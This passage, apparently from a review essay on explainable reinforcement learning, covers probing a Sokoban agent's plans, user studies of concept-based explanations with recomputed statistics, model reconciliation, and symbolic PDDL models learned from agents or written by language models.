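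For each square, their probes predicted the direction of the agent's next step onto it and of its next push of a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. A probe given only the network's 32 numbers for a square did far better than one given the contents of that square on the board. Adding the neighbouring squares' numbers hardly improved the predictions, so the network seems to store its plan for each square at the matching position in its layers.

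Together, the predictions form paths from the boxes to the targets. The paths seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a blocked route. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves before acting, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate during the wait, as one would expect if the agent was using the time to improve its plan.

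The Sokoban agent might still not act on this plan. Agent B's network could contain a clear signal for the skull, simply because the skull is on the screen, while its jump depends only on Joe's position. To find out, the researchers changed the Sokoban agent's apparent plan. For each answer k, the probe has a vector w_k, and it scores that answer by multiplying this vector with the numbers g for the square. Adding the vector to those numbers,

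g′ = g + w_k

pushes the network towards representing answer k at that square.

The researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with vectors of similar size from untrained, random probes.

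| Layer changed | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors nearly always changed the agent's own route and usually changed the box's. In most cases, the random vectors also worked about 30% of the time, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their success varied greatly between sets. The trained vectors still did much better, especially in the third layer, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the plan that the probes detect.

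The tests used 25 basic designs for each kind of route, which the researchers rotated and mirrored to make 200 levels. Adding a vector can also produce activations that the network would never reach in normal play. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the point when the probes could detect its plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) goes further with a Sokoban agent of the same type, examining the network's weights and how its activations change over time to work out the planning algorithm itself.

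The probes in this study detect what the agent is going to do. A user who asks why it didn't push a box to the right needs to know which fact about the board ruled that out. The same procedure could test whether a learned precondition ruled out an action. For the two Montezuma agents, researchers would train a probe for "skull on the left" on each network's activations, then subtract the probe's vector just before the jump. Agent A should then walk left, and agent B should still jump.

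This requires access to the network, which has to encode the skull in a way that a simple probe can find. If someone knows which bytes of the game's memory control the skull, moving the skull and running the policy again would be easier. If the agent still jumps, the skull was not necessary for its decision. If the agent walks left, the skull did affect the decision, although the test wouldn't show how the network arrived at it.

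## What the user studies measured

A precondition may not help the person who asked for it, even if it is true and matches the agent's reasons. Testing whether it helps requires an experiment with people, and such experiments are rarer than new methods. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

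Some user studies of concept-based and symbolic explanations ask people which explanation they like, others have people do the task themselves, and others have them predict what will happen.

### Which explanation people preferred

Sreedharan and colleagues showed 40 students a plan, a foil and two explanations of why the plan was better. Half saw a foil from Montezuma's Revenge that failed, and half saw one from Sokoban that had too high a cost. One explanation used concepts, naming either the missing precondition or the minimum costs associated with certain facts. The other gave only the action that failed and the state it failed in, or the exact cost of each step. The students chose the more useful explanation and rated how complete it was.

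For failures, 19 out of 20 participants chose the concepts. For costs, the paper gives 16 out of 20 in the main text but 14 out of 20 in the appendix. The table compares the printed p-values with the probability of getting at least that many heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin.

| Foil | Chose concepts | Printed p-value | Fair coin, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 19 of 20 | 0.00000001 | 0.00002 |
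| Costs more (main text) | 16 of 20 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| Costs more (appendix) | 14 of 20 | – | 0.058 |

The printed p-value for failures is far too small, but the correct one is still low enough to rule out luck. For costs, the conclusion depends on which count is right. A count of 16 would be good evidence of a preference, but 14 misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The printed p-value of 0.03 fits neither count, even with a two-sided test, which gives 0.012 for 16 and 0.115 for 14.

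The completeness ratings suggest that 14 of the 20 students, not 16, chose the concept-based cost explanations. Students rated the explanation they had chosen, and the average for these explanations was 3.214 out of 5. Fourteen whole-number ratings that add up to 45 give this average, but no 16 whole-number ratings do. With 14 out of 20, the true share of people who prefer concepts could be anywhere from 46% to 88%, so the paper's claim about costs is plausible but not established.

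The preference for concept-based explanations may also have been weaker for costs because the alternative was more informative. Someone who asks why walking left fails learns almost nothing from being told that it fails, but a list of exact costs at least identifies the high-cost step. The concept-based explanations were correct in both cases, so the study can't show whether people would have rejected a wrong one that confirmed their suspicions.

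The ratings for completeness were moderate, at 3.47 for failures and 3.21 for costs. The few students who commented mostly wanted to know more about the model, such as which actions would have worked in the state where the foil failed.

### Solving Sokoban with a hidden rule

Another 60 students played the version of Sokoban in which the player can push the box only while a switch is on. They had three minutes to solve it, with a bonus for the fastest. If they pushed with the switch off, they saw an explanation and had to start again. One group learned which precondition was missing. The other saw a saliency map and a note that an AI agent would focus on the highlighted parts. The researchers made the maps from an agent they had trained on the same game, and the highlighted area always included the switch.

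They discarded 12 responses because the students had not reported looking at the explanation. This could bias the comparison if people ignored one kind of explanation more often than the other. The results for the remaining 48 were as follows, with the paper's 95% margins:

| | Concept explanation (23 people) | Saliency map (25 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to finish | 43.8 ± 12.6 | 134.2 ± 61.7 | 0.021 |
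| Steps to finish | 35.9 ± 9.7 | 52.6 ± 11.1 | 0.038 |

The saliency group took three times as long but only one and a half times as many steps, so slower play accounted for much of the extra time. Perhaps they were studying the map. The margin of 61.7 seconds is also puzzling, because 25 recorded times averaging 134 seconds could have a margin of at most about 33 seconds if nobody exceeded the three-minute limit. Either some players went well over the limit or the figure is mislabelled in the paper.

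Sreedharan and his co-authors chose saliency maps because they knew of no other method that could explain this failure without extra knowledge. The maps are a reasonable comparison for choosing among existing methods, but a poor one for testing whether concepts help, because only the sentence gives the player the rule. A bright patch over the switch can't show whether the switch should be on or off. Saliency maps also did badly in Towers and colleagues' study, where people who used them to guess an agent's goal were right 22.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

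A better control would be a sentence that draws attention to the switch without stating the rule, such as "the switch matters here". If players did just as well with that, the precondition would have added little. Another group could get a list of every fact that was absent when the push failed. Comparing their results with the concept group's would show whether it was worth searching for the one fact that mattered. A group with no explanation would show whether the maps helped at all or just slowed people down.

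### Learning to play from an expert's concepts

Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, tested whether concepts help people learn a game from an expert. They define concepts more narrowly, requiring each one to relate to the goal. "Blocks an opponent's win" qualifies, but a fact such as "skull on the left" would not.

Novices recruited online played three scored games, watched a trained agent play, and then played three more. While they watched, they saw one kind of explanation or none. In Connect 4, an explanation might be "play column 4 because it gives control of the centre and makes three in a row". In Lunar Lander, the player fires engines to land a spacecraft. There were 75 participants for Connect 4 and 105 for Lunar Lander, with 15 for each kind of explanation. The table shows the average change in their score per move.

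| Explanation shown | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.039 | −0.051 |
| The action only | −0.041 | −0.049 |
| The action and its value compared with the others | −0.104 | −0.067 |
| Correct concepts, from expert rules | 0.256 | – |
| Concepts chosen by a trained model | 0.215 | −0.043 |
| The same, with repeated patterns grouped | – | 0.100 |
| The same, with less urgent concepts removed | – | 0.034 |
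| The same, with both changes | – | 0.156 |

In Connect 4, participants improved significantly more when given the model's concepts than when given no explanation, the action alone or the action values. The group without explanations also watched the expert, so seeing good play can't account for the difference, as it could in the AlphaZero teaching study.

However, the scoring favoured people who had seen the concepts. A Connect 4 player earned 10 points for winning, 5 for blocking a win, and 1 each for making three in a row or taking the centre. The explanations taught these same concepts, so players could raise their scores by following them without winning more games. The share of games won would have been a fairer measure, though novices may have beaten the strong opponent too rarely for it to show a difference.

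The full concept explanations didn't help in Lunar Lander, probably because they hardly varied. Until the craft landed, each included moving closer to the centre, slowing down and reducing tilt, whether the agent fired an engine or did nothing. The version with both changes kept only the concepts that mattered at that moment and combined repeated steps into a single instruction, such as alternating the left and right engines to reduce tilt. It was significantly better than the full explanations and all three of the simpler conditions. A search that returns one missing precondition avoids this problem, but a cost explanation that attaches a fact to every step of a long foil could have it.

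The action-value explanations of Das and colleagues give numbers without the facts behind them, so they are closer to the plain list of costs in the preference study than to the cost explanations of Sreedharan and colleagues. Das and colleagues liken them to those cost explanations.

Explanations may also help less once people have found a good strategy. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), experienced video-game players worked with a trained agent that explained its behaviour. Those who heard the explanations improved fastest but ended up no better than the others. The paper suggests that explanations speed up adaptation, but its comparison of spoken and written explanations involved only 24 people, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.313).

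### Predicting what will happen

Verma and colleagues tested whether descriptions of an agent's capabilities make its behaviour easier to predict. They recruited 108 people online and split them into two equal groups. One group read descriptions of the keystrokes in the Zelda-like game, and the other read descriptions of six learned capabilities, such as defeating Ganon. Each person then answered five questions. For each question, they saw two pictures of the game and had to identify the sequence that would lead from the first to the second.

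The capability group answered all five questions significantly faster and got more of them right. The analysis covered 41 people in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. (That makes 84, but removing the 23 responses the paper reports discarding would leave 85.) Most of the capability group also understood the descriptions. When matching each of the six descriptions to one of eight short phrases, everyone got four right. For the other two, 91% recognised "go next to door" and 84% recognised "pick key". The 16% who missed "pick key" chose "break key".

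The two groups had different answers to choose from, so their times are hard to compare. The capability group chose between short sequences of named capabilities. The keystroke group had to trace sequences of more than ten key presses across the board, which would take longer even for someone who understood the agent perfectly. The questions were also about what Link could do, not what a particular agent would do. A fairer test would show both groups the same pictures of possible outcomes and ask which one the agent would bring about.

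*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) came closer to testing predictions about learned agents. Its agents are simulated robots that work in teams, and each robot has its own policy and a limited view of its surroundings. The method uses recorded episodes to find a short logical formula that separates the situations where certain robots complete a task from those where they don't. It then turns the formula into a sentence, using "must" for conditions whose order is known and "may" for those whose order is uncertain. For example, task A must be complete before robots 2 and 4 can do task C, and task B may also need to be complete.

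In one study, 21 people answered questions about a search-and-rescue team of four robots. For the "why not" questions, they saw a map where the robots had failed to complete a task, read an explanation, and then predicted what would happen on a second map. Everyone used both the new method and a baseline, which applied Hayes and Shah's method to each robot separately and merged the results.

People answered significantly more questions correctly with the new explanations. The average gain was two to three times as large as the variation in gains from person to person, depending on the type of question. This is strong evidence that the new explanations are better than the baseline, but the baseline lacked information that the questions called for, because it described each robot separately and couldn't express uncertainty about the order of tasks. The study therefore supports including teamwork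 and uncertainty in a symbolic explanation. It doesn't show how such explanations compare with other kinds, such as a video of the team at work.

Prediction tasks can also be too easy. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that asking people to predict an agent's next action works as a test only if the explanation doesn't mention that action, because otherwise a correct answer shows only that they read the explanation.

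A harder test is to hide a known quirk in an agent and see whether people can find it. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a study in which participants have to identify what triggers a driving agent to switch to a second policy. After the switch, one agent favours the top lane and another tries to hit other cars. The same design would suit the two Montezuma agents, one of which jumps because of the skull and the other because of its position on the floor. Participants would read that walking left requires "skull not on the left", then predict what each agent does when the skull moves. Their predictions for the second agent would show whether the explanation had misled them.

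### Ratings compared with results

Several of these studies also asked people what they thought of the explanations, but these opinions were a poor guide to how much the explanations had helped. In Das and colleagues' study, people in every group tended to agree that their play had improved, including those who saw no explanations and whose scores had not gone up.

Towers and colleagues tested 100 people with four kinds of explanation, none of them based on a user's concepts. They trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Participants had to work out an agent's goal from an explanation of one decision.

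| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action, described in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but their answers based on it were barely better than chance. When they were very confident in those answers, they were right only 21% of the time. They rated the expected rewards lowest, although these were the second most useful.

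In a separate study of summaries of a whole team's behaviour, Boggess and colleagues found that 20 people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline. Yet the participants rated the new summaries significantly higher on only one of seven scales, completeness. They knew their scores before they gave their ratings, which may partly explain even that difference.

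## Which planning explanation methods still work with a learned symbolic model

Planning researchers have developed other kinds of explanation besides refuting a foil. In their 2026 overview, Baier and colleagues argue that no explanation method is in principle limited to the field where it began. They think planning and reinforcement learning researchers work on different problems mainly because their systems provide different information. A planner has a complete, readable model of its task, but the explainer of a learned agent has only the symbolic model it can build by sampling. A method therefore carries over only if that model contains enough information to answer the question.

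| The user's question | What the symbolic model has to get right |
|---|---|
| Why does this foil fail? | One precondition that was missing when it failed |
| Why does this foil cost more? | Minimum costs for enough of the foil's steps |
| What is this action in the plan for? | The action's effects and the preconditions of later actions |
| What have I misunderstood about the task? | The points where the agent's model and the user's differ |
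| Why not a plan that uses the ladder? | The best of all the plans that use it |
| Does any plan exist? Is this one optimal? Do these goals always conflict? | Every state and action that a plan could use |

A partial local model can answer the first two questions, as the searches for preconditions and costs showed. Answering the third requires a causal link, so the system also needs effects, which the precondition search doesn't learn. It can get them by running the plan and recording which of the user's facts change at each step. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest describing a plan more simply, by demonstrating it, reporting its total cost and listing the concepts that hold at each step, but such a list doesn't show which facts the later actions depend on.

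The first two questions also assume that the user spells out the foil. People often leave it out, as Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report of a 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. Someone who asks "Why did you open the door?" may have expected the agent to leave it closed or to open a window. Participants suggested guessing a foil close to what the agent did, choosing from a list of common alternatives, or having the user confirm the guess.

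In the fifth question, the user gives only a condition. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats such questions as extra constraints on the planning problem, so the planner can replan with the ladder required. With a learned agent, the explainer could search the simulator for a plan that uses the ladder and treat it as the foil. Unless the search is exhaustive, this shows only that one ladder plan is worse, but the user asked about all of them.

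### Correcting a user's mistaken model

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, argue that an agent shouldn't explain its plan only in terms of its own model, because the user may be judging the plan by a different one. If M_A is the agent's model and M_U is the user's, the system looks for a set of changes E such that

π is optimal in M_U + E

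where π is the agent's plan and every change in E agrees with M_A. It usually prefers the smallest such set. There may be several, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users value some of these equivalent corrections more than others.

A warehouse example from Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, shows why the user's model matters. A new employee wonders why a package-carrying robot sometimes detours to a docking station. The robot goes there to recharge, and it also has to bring fragile boxes there for a quality check. If the robot has gone to recharge but the employee thinks its battery is full, the system has to correct that belief, because telling them that the station recharges batteries won't help. Giving them the robot's entire model would cover every possible misunderstanding but could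 easily overwhelm them.

Sreedharan and colleagues describe their foil method as a special case of model reconciliation in which the user's model is empty. Everything the system learns about the task then counts as new to the user, so the system can choose any precondition or cost that rules out the foil. The method needs only one model because it doesn't have to infer what the user believes.

However, the system can't tell which mistake led to the question. Suppose the user knows that skulls are deadly but thinks Joe has a sword. Telling them that moving left requires "skull not on the left" would not correct that mistake. The foil method also has a smaller goal than full reconciliation, which aims to make the agent's plan optimal in the user's model. Refuting one foil rules out only one alternative plan, so a user who wrongly thinks that jumping has a cost of 100 could go on proposing other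 routes.

When nobody has written down the user's model, a system can try to learn how people react to explanations. In the method from the warehouse paper, people with beliefs similar to the user's read a few messages, such as "the robot slips with probability 0.25 in grey cells". They then see one step of the robot's behaviour and label it as understandable or not. The system learns to predict these labels, so it can look for a set of messages that takes little effort to convey and would make the whole behaviour understandable. The method assumes that the order of the messages doesn't matter. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) instead uses a dialogue in which the robot proposes an explanation in each round and learns about the user's model from their response. It represents the robot's model and the user's model as logic programs.

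Learned preconditions and costs could serve as the messages in either method. Baier and colleagues consider model reconciliation relevant to reinforcement learning but report that researchers have done very little to adapt it.

### Claims about every possible plan

The last row of the table is the hardest, because one missing transition can make the answer false. Suppose a robot starts in room A with three units of battery and must reach room D. Each move uses one unit. The learned model contains doors from A to B, B to C and C to D. The simulator also has a hatch from A straight to D, but the explainer never sampled it.

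| Statement based on the learned model | Is it true in the simulator? |
|---|---|
| The three-move route through B and C is the shortest | No, the hatch takes one move |
| If the door from B to C is locked, the robot can't reach D | No, it can use the hatch |
| The robot can't reach D with any battery left | No, it arrives with two units |
| If the door from B to C is locked, the route through B and C fails because that door must be unlocked | Yes |

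The first three are claims about optimality, the existence of a plan, and a conflict between two goals. The fourth refutes one foil, and the hatch does not affect it.

Sampling can easily miss rare transitions. If each sample has a one in 1,000 chance of trying the hatch, 500 independent samples will miss it 61% of the time. Restricting the model to states near the plan and the foil makes this worse, because a shortcut may lie outside that region. The proof that a local model preserves preferences covers only plans whose states are all in the model.

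The planning group at the Dagstuhl seminar listed soundness and coverage among the formal guarantees to look for in an explanation. An explanation is sound if it is consistent with the underlying system, and it has coverage if it includes everything relevant to the decision. A sound statement about one action can be enough to refute a foil, but a claim that no plan exists requires coverage of the whole task.

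An inexact model can still show that a task has no plan, as long as it never rules out anything that is possible. If there is no plan even in a model that allows too much, there is none in the real task. The smallest sets of preconditions in Aineto and Scala's algorithm are a step towards such a model, though it would also need equally permissive assumptions about effects. Stern and Juba's safe models can't show that a task has no plan, because they may rule out actions that are possible. A permissive model learned from few samples may allow so much that it can't be used to prove anything.

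In a small task, an exhaustive search of the simulator could answer these questions reliably, but it would not give the user an explanation in their own concepts.

### The case for translating agents into PDDL

Sreedharan and Kambhampati argue for translating the relevant part of an opaque agent's task into PDDL so that researchers can apply explanation methods the planning community has already developed. Much of symbolic AI works the same way, by rewriting a problem in an equivalent form that existing tools handle better.

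They also propose keeping each precondition or cost that the system learns. The system could then reuse them for later questions about the same action, or combine several into a larger model. This would save samples, but the system would also have to store the region where each one applies, since a precondition learned on the first screen can be wrong later in the game, once Joe has the sword.

Translation could also let users correct the agent. A user who knows something about the task that the agent doesn't could change the symbolic model, and the agent could take the change into account. Sreedharan and Kambhampati consider this important when people and agents plan together, but they leave open how to feed the change back into an agent whose own model is unreadable.

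The opposing case starts from a view that Sreedharan and Kambhampati acknowledge is mainstream in reinforcement learning: human-designed features hold agents back because they rule out more general and scalable methods. Using the user's concepts only for explanation avoids this problem. But if an agent does better because it uses patterns that nobody can name, a translation into named concepts will leave out what makes its decisions good. Sreedharan and Kambhampati give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program, whose novel moves may depend on patterns people have no concept for.

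Go also shows that a correct symbolic model may not be enough. Its basic rules, such as the requirement that a stone be placed on an empty point, are easy to write in PDDL. But a user's alternative move is usually legal and costs the same as the agent's, so the precondition and cost searches would find no failed precondition or higher cost. The moves differ in how the rest of the game is likely to go. The foil method suits tasks in which bad choices lead to failures or measurable costs, as in Sokoban or many robot tasks. In a game like Go, the user would need concepts for the quality of a position, and perhaps lessons like those the grandmasters received from AlphaZero.

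The seminar's participants listed it as an open question how a system can even notice that its user's concepts are inadequate.

### Chance, partial observation and extended actions

Sreedharan and colleagues propose extending their foil method to three other settings, but they tested it only on deterministic games.

When outcomes depend on chance, running the foil many times and explaining the worst outcome can be misleading. If a foil fails 2% of the time, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 runs will fail. The agent's own plan might fail just as often, so the system should run both plans the same number of times and compare their failure rates and average costs.

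The searches would also need to change if actions had random outcomes. An action could then fail by chance even when all its preconditions hold. With no unmet precondition to find, the search would either return an irrelevant fact or wrongly report that the vocabulary is incomplete. Repeating the action in the same state would reveal many of these cases. Random costs cause a similar problem. If an attack costs 500 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise, the highest correct lower bound on its cost is 1, although the average is about 450.

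One version of model reconciliation handles tasks with random outcomes. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues allow the user's model to differ from the agent's in its transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. They count observed behaviour as explained if, after the user's model is corrected, an optimal policy in that model would produce the behaviour with a probability above some small threshold. Sometimes no correction can achieve this, because the user may simply have seen something unlikely. For example, a robot that slips with probability 0.25 will slip four times in a row only 0.4% of the time. Verma and colleagues used QACE to learn symbolic capability models with uncertain outcomes, but they didn't use those models to refute foils.

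**Partial observation.** If the agent can't see everything, or the user sees something different from the agent, Sreedharan and colleagues would use the same history-based detectors as for concepts that depend on the past. These could detect facts that no single observation reveals, but an explanation also has to distinguish what was true from what the agent could have known. For example, if a robot takes a long route because it hasn't seen that a door is open, an explanation based on the simulator's full state would give no reason to reject the user's shorter route through that door.

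The seminar's participants suggested explanations based on the agent's beliefs. For example, a car could explain that it is going ahead because it believes there is no cyclist on its left, and that it would have acted differently without that belief. Azirar and colleagues define a suitable representation, in which each fact has a probability of being true, but they tested it only with yes-or-no facts.

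**Extended and continuous actions.** Reinforcement learning researchers model actions that take many small movements, such as picking up a cup, as options, each with its own policy, a set of states where it can start and a condition for stopping. Sreedharan and colleagues would run the whole option in the simulator, learn its precondition from the states where it can start, and use its expected cost from start to finish.

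Verma and colleagues' capability models come closest to a test of this, though they don't include costs. Extended actions also make failures harder to explain. A robot may fail to pick up a cup because the cup is out of reach or because the robot's controller works poorly, and a precondition for the action would not separate these causes.

### Symbolic models written by language models

A newer shortcut is to have a language model write the PDDL from a task description, without sampling the agent. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a short description, the action names and tools for checking its work. The language model writes the predicates, preconditions and effects, corrects syntax errors and runs a planner. Given a second prompt, it then looks for mistakes in the resulting plan, and the cycle repeats.

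The researchers translated each plan into the actions of a separate simulator and ran it there. With DeepSeek v4 Flash as the language model, the plans solved 89.6% of 106 test problems. Two earlier methods of writing PDDL solved 45.3% and 34.9%, and two methods in which the language model planned directly solved 74.5% and 69.8%. Results depended heavily on the language model, and the weakest of the six tested solved none. The researchers ran each configuration once and used only deterministic, fully observed tasks.

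A working plan doesn't prove that the model behind it is correct, and Laule and colleagues don't claim that their models are equivalent to the originals. In one of their tasks, a robot moves coloured rings between pegs and can't take a ring from under another one. The task description omits this rule, and the language models often left it out. Removing the step that checks plans for mistakes cut success on this task from 93.3% to 40%. Even the remaining successes may include models without the rule, because a plan that never takes a covered ring works with or without it. If a user proposed taking a covered ring as a foil, such a model would wrongly accept it.

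Other work finds the same gap between usable and correct models. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) measures whether generated descriptions of starting states and goals match reference versions separately from whether they pass the operational checks. Between 27% and 42% of the descriptions had the same meaning as the reference on one benchmark, and between 71% and 84% did on another, depending on whether the prompt included examples.

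*SPAR* (2025), which generates models for drones, tests a generated model against the true one in both directions. Running the generated model's plans in the true model can expose missing preconditions, and running the true model's plans in the generated model can expose invented preconditions. For explanations, researchers should also test plans that ought to fail and check whether the generated model rejects them for the right reason.

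A more basic difficulty is that a language model relies on how things usually work, while the user is asking about this agent's task. For Sokoban, a language model would probably write a model in which every push costs the same, because it has no way to infer that pushing from a pink cell costs 10 in one researcher's variant. In *Agent2World* (2025), one component searches the web to fill gaps in the task description, and others test the resulting model with simulations. Web search may help with an ordinary kitchen, but no website would have listed the cost of the attack action that Sreedharan and colleagues added to Montezuma's Revenge. More capable language models will make fewer mistakes in PDDL, but they can't supply facts that appear only in the agent's internal model.

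The system can get those facts by trying actions. *One Life to Learn* (2025) explores a game that involves chance and infers its rules. It writes the rules in Python because standard PDDL can't easily describe random events, and language models write Python much better than the probabilistic version of PDDL. An explainer would still have to extract preconditions from that code before using most planning explanation methods.

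In Azirar and colleagues' system, a vision-language model only names the facts in each state, and the simulator determines what every action does. The system solved 60% to 100% of the problems in six test domains, compared with 12% to 44% when the vision-language model wrote the whole plan. An explainer could divide the work similarly, with the language model suggesting concepts and likely preconditions and the precondition search testing them on the internal model. A wrong suggestion would then mostly just require extra samples, although it could still pass the tests by coincidence.

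General knowledge may be more useful when the agent's own model is wrong. Baier and colleagues' overview includes events that the system's model did not capture among its open problems. If a robot drops a plate because the plate is wet, and its internal model does not represent wetness, sampling from that model will not reveal the cause. Participants at Dagstuhl were interested in using language models to explain such side effects. The system would then have to test the language model's suggestion in the real world.
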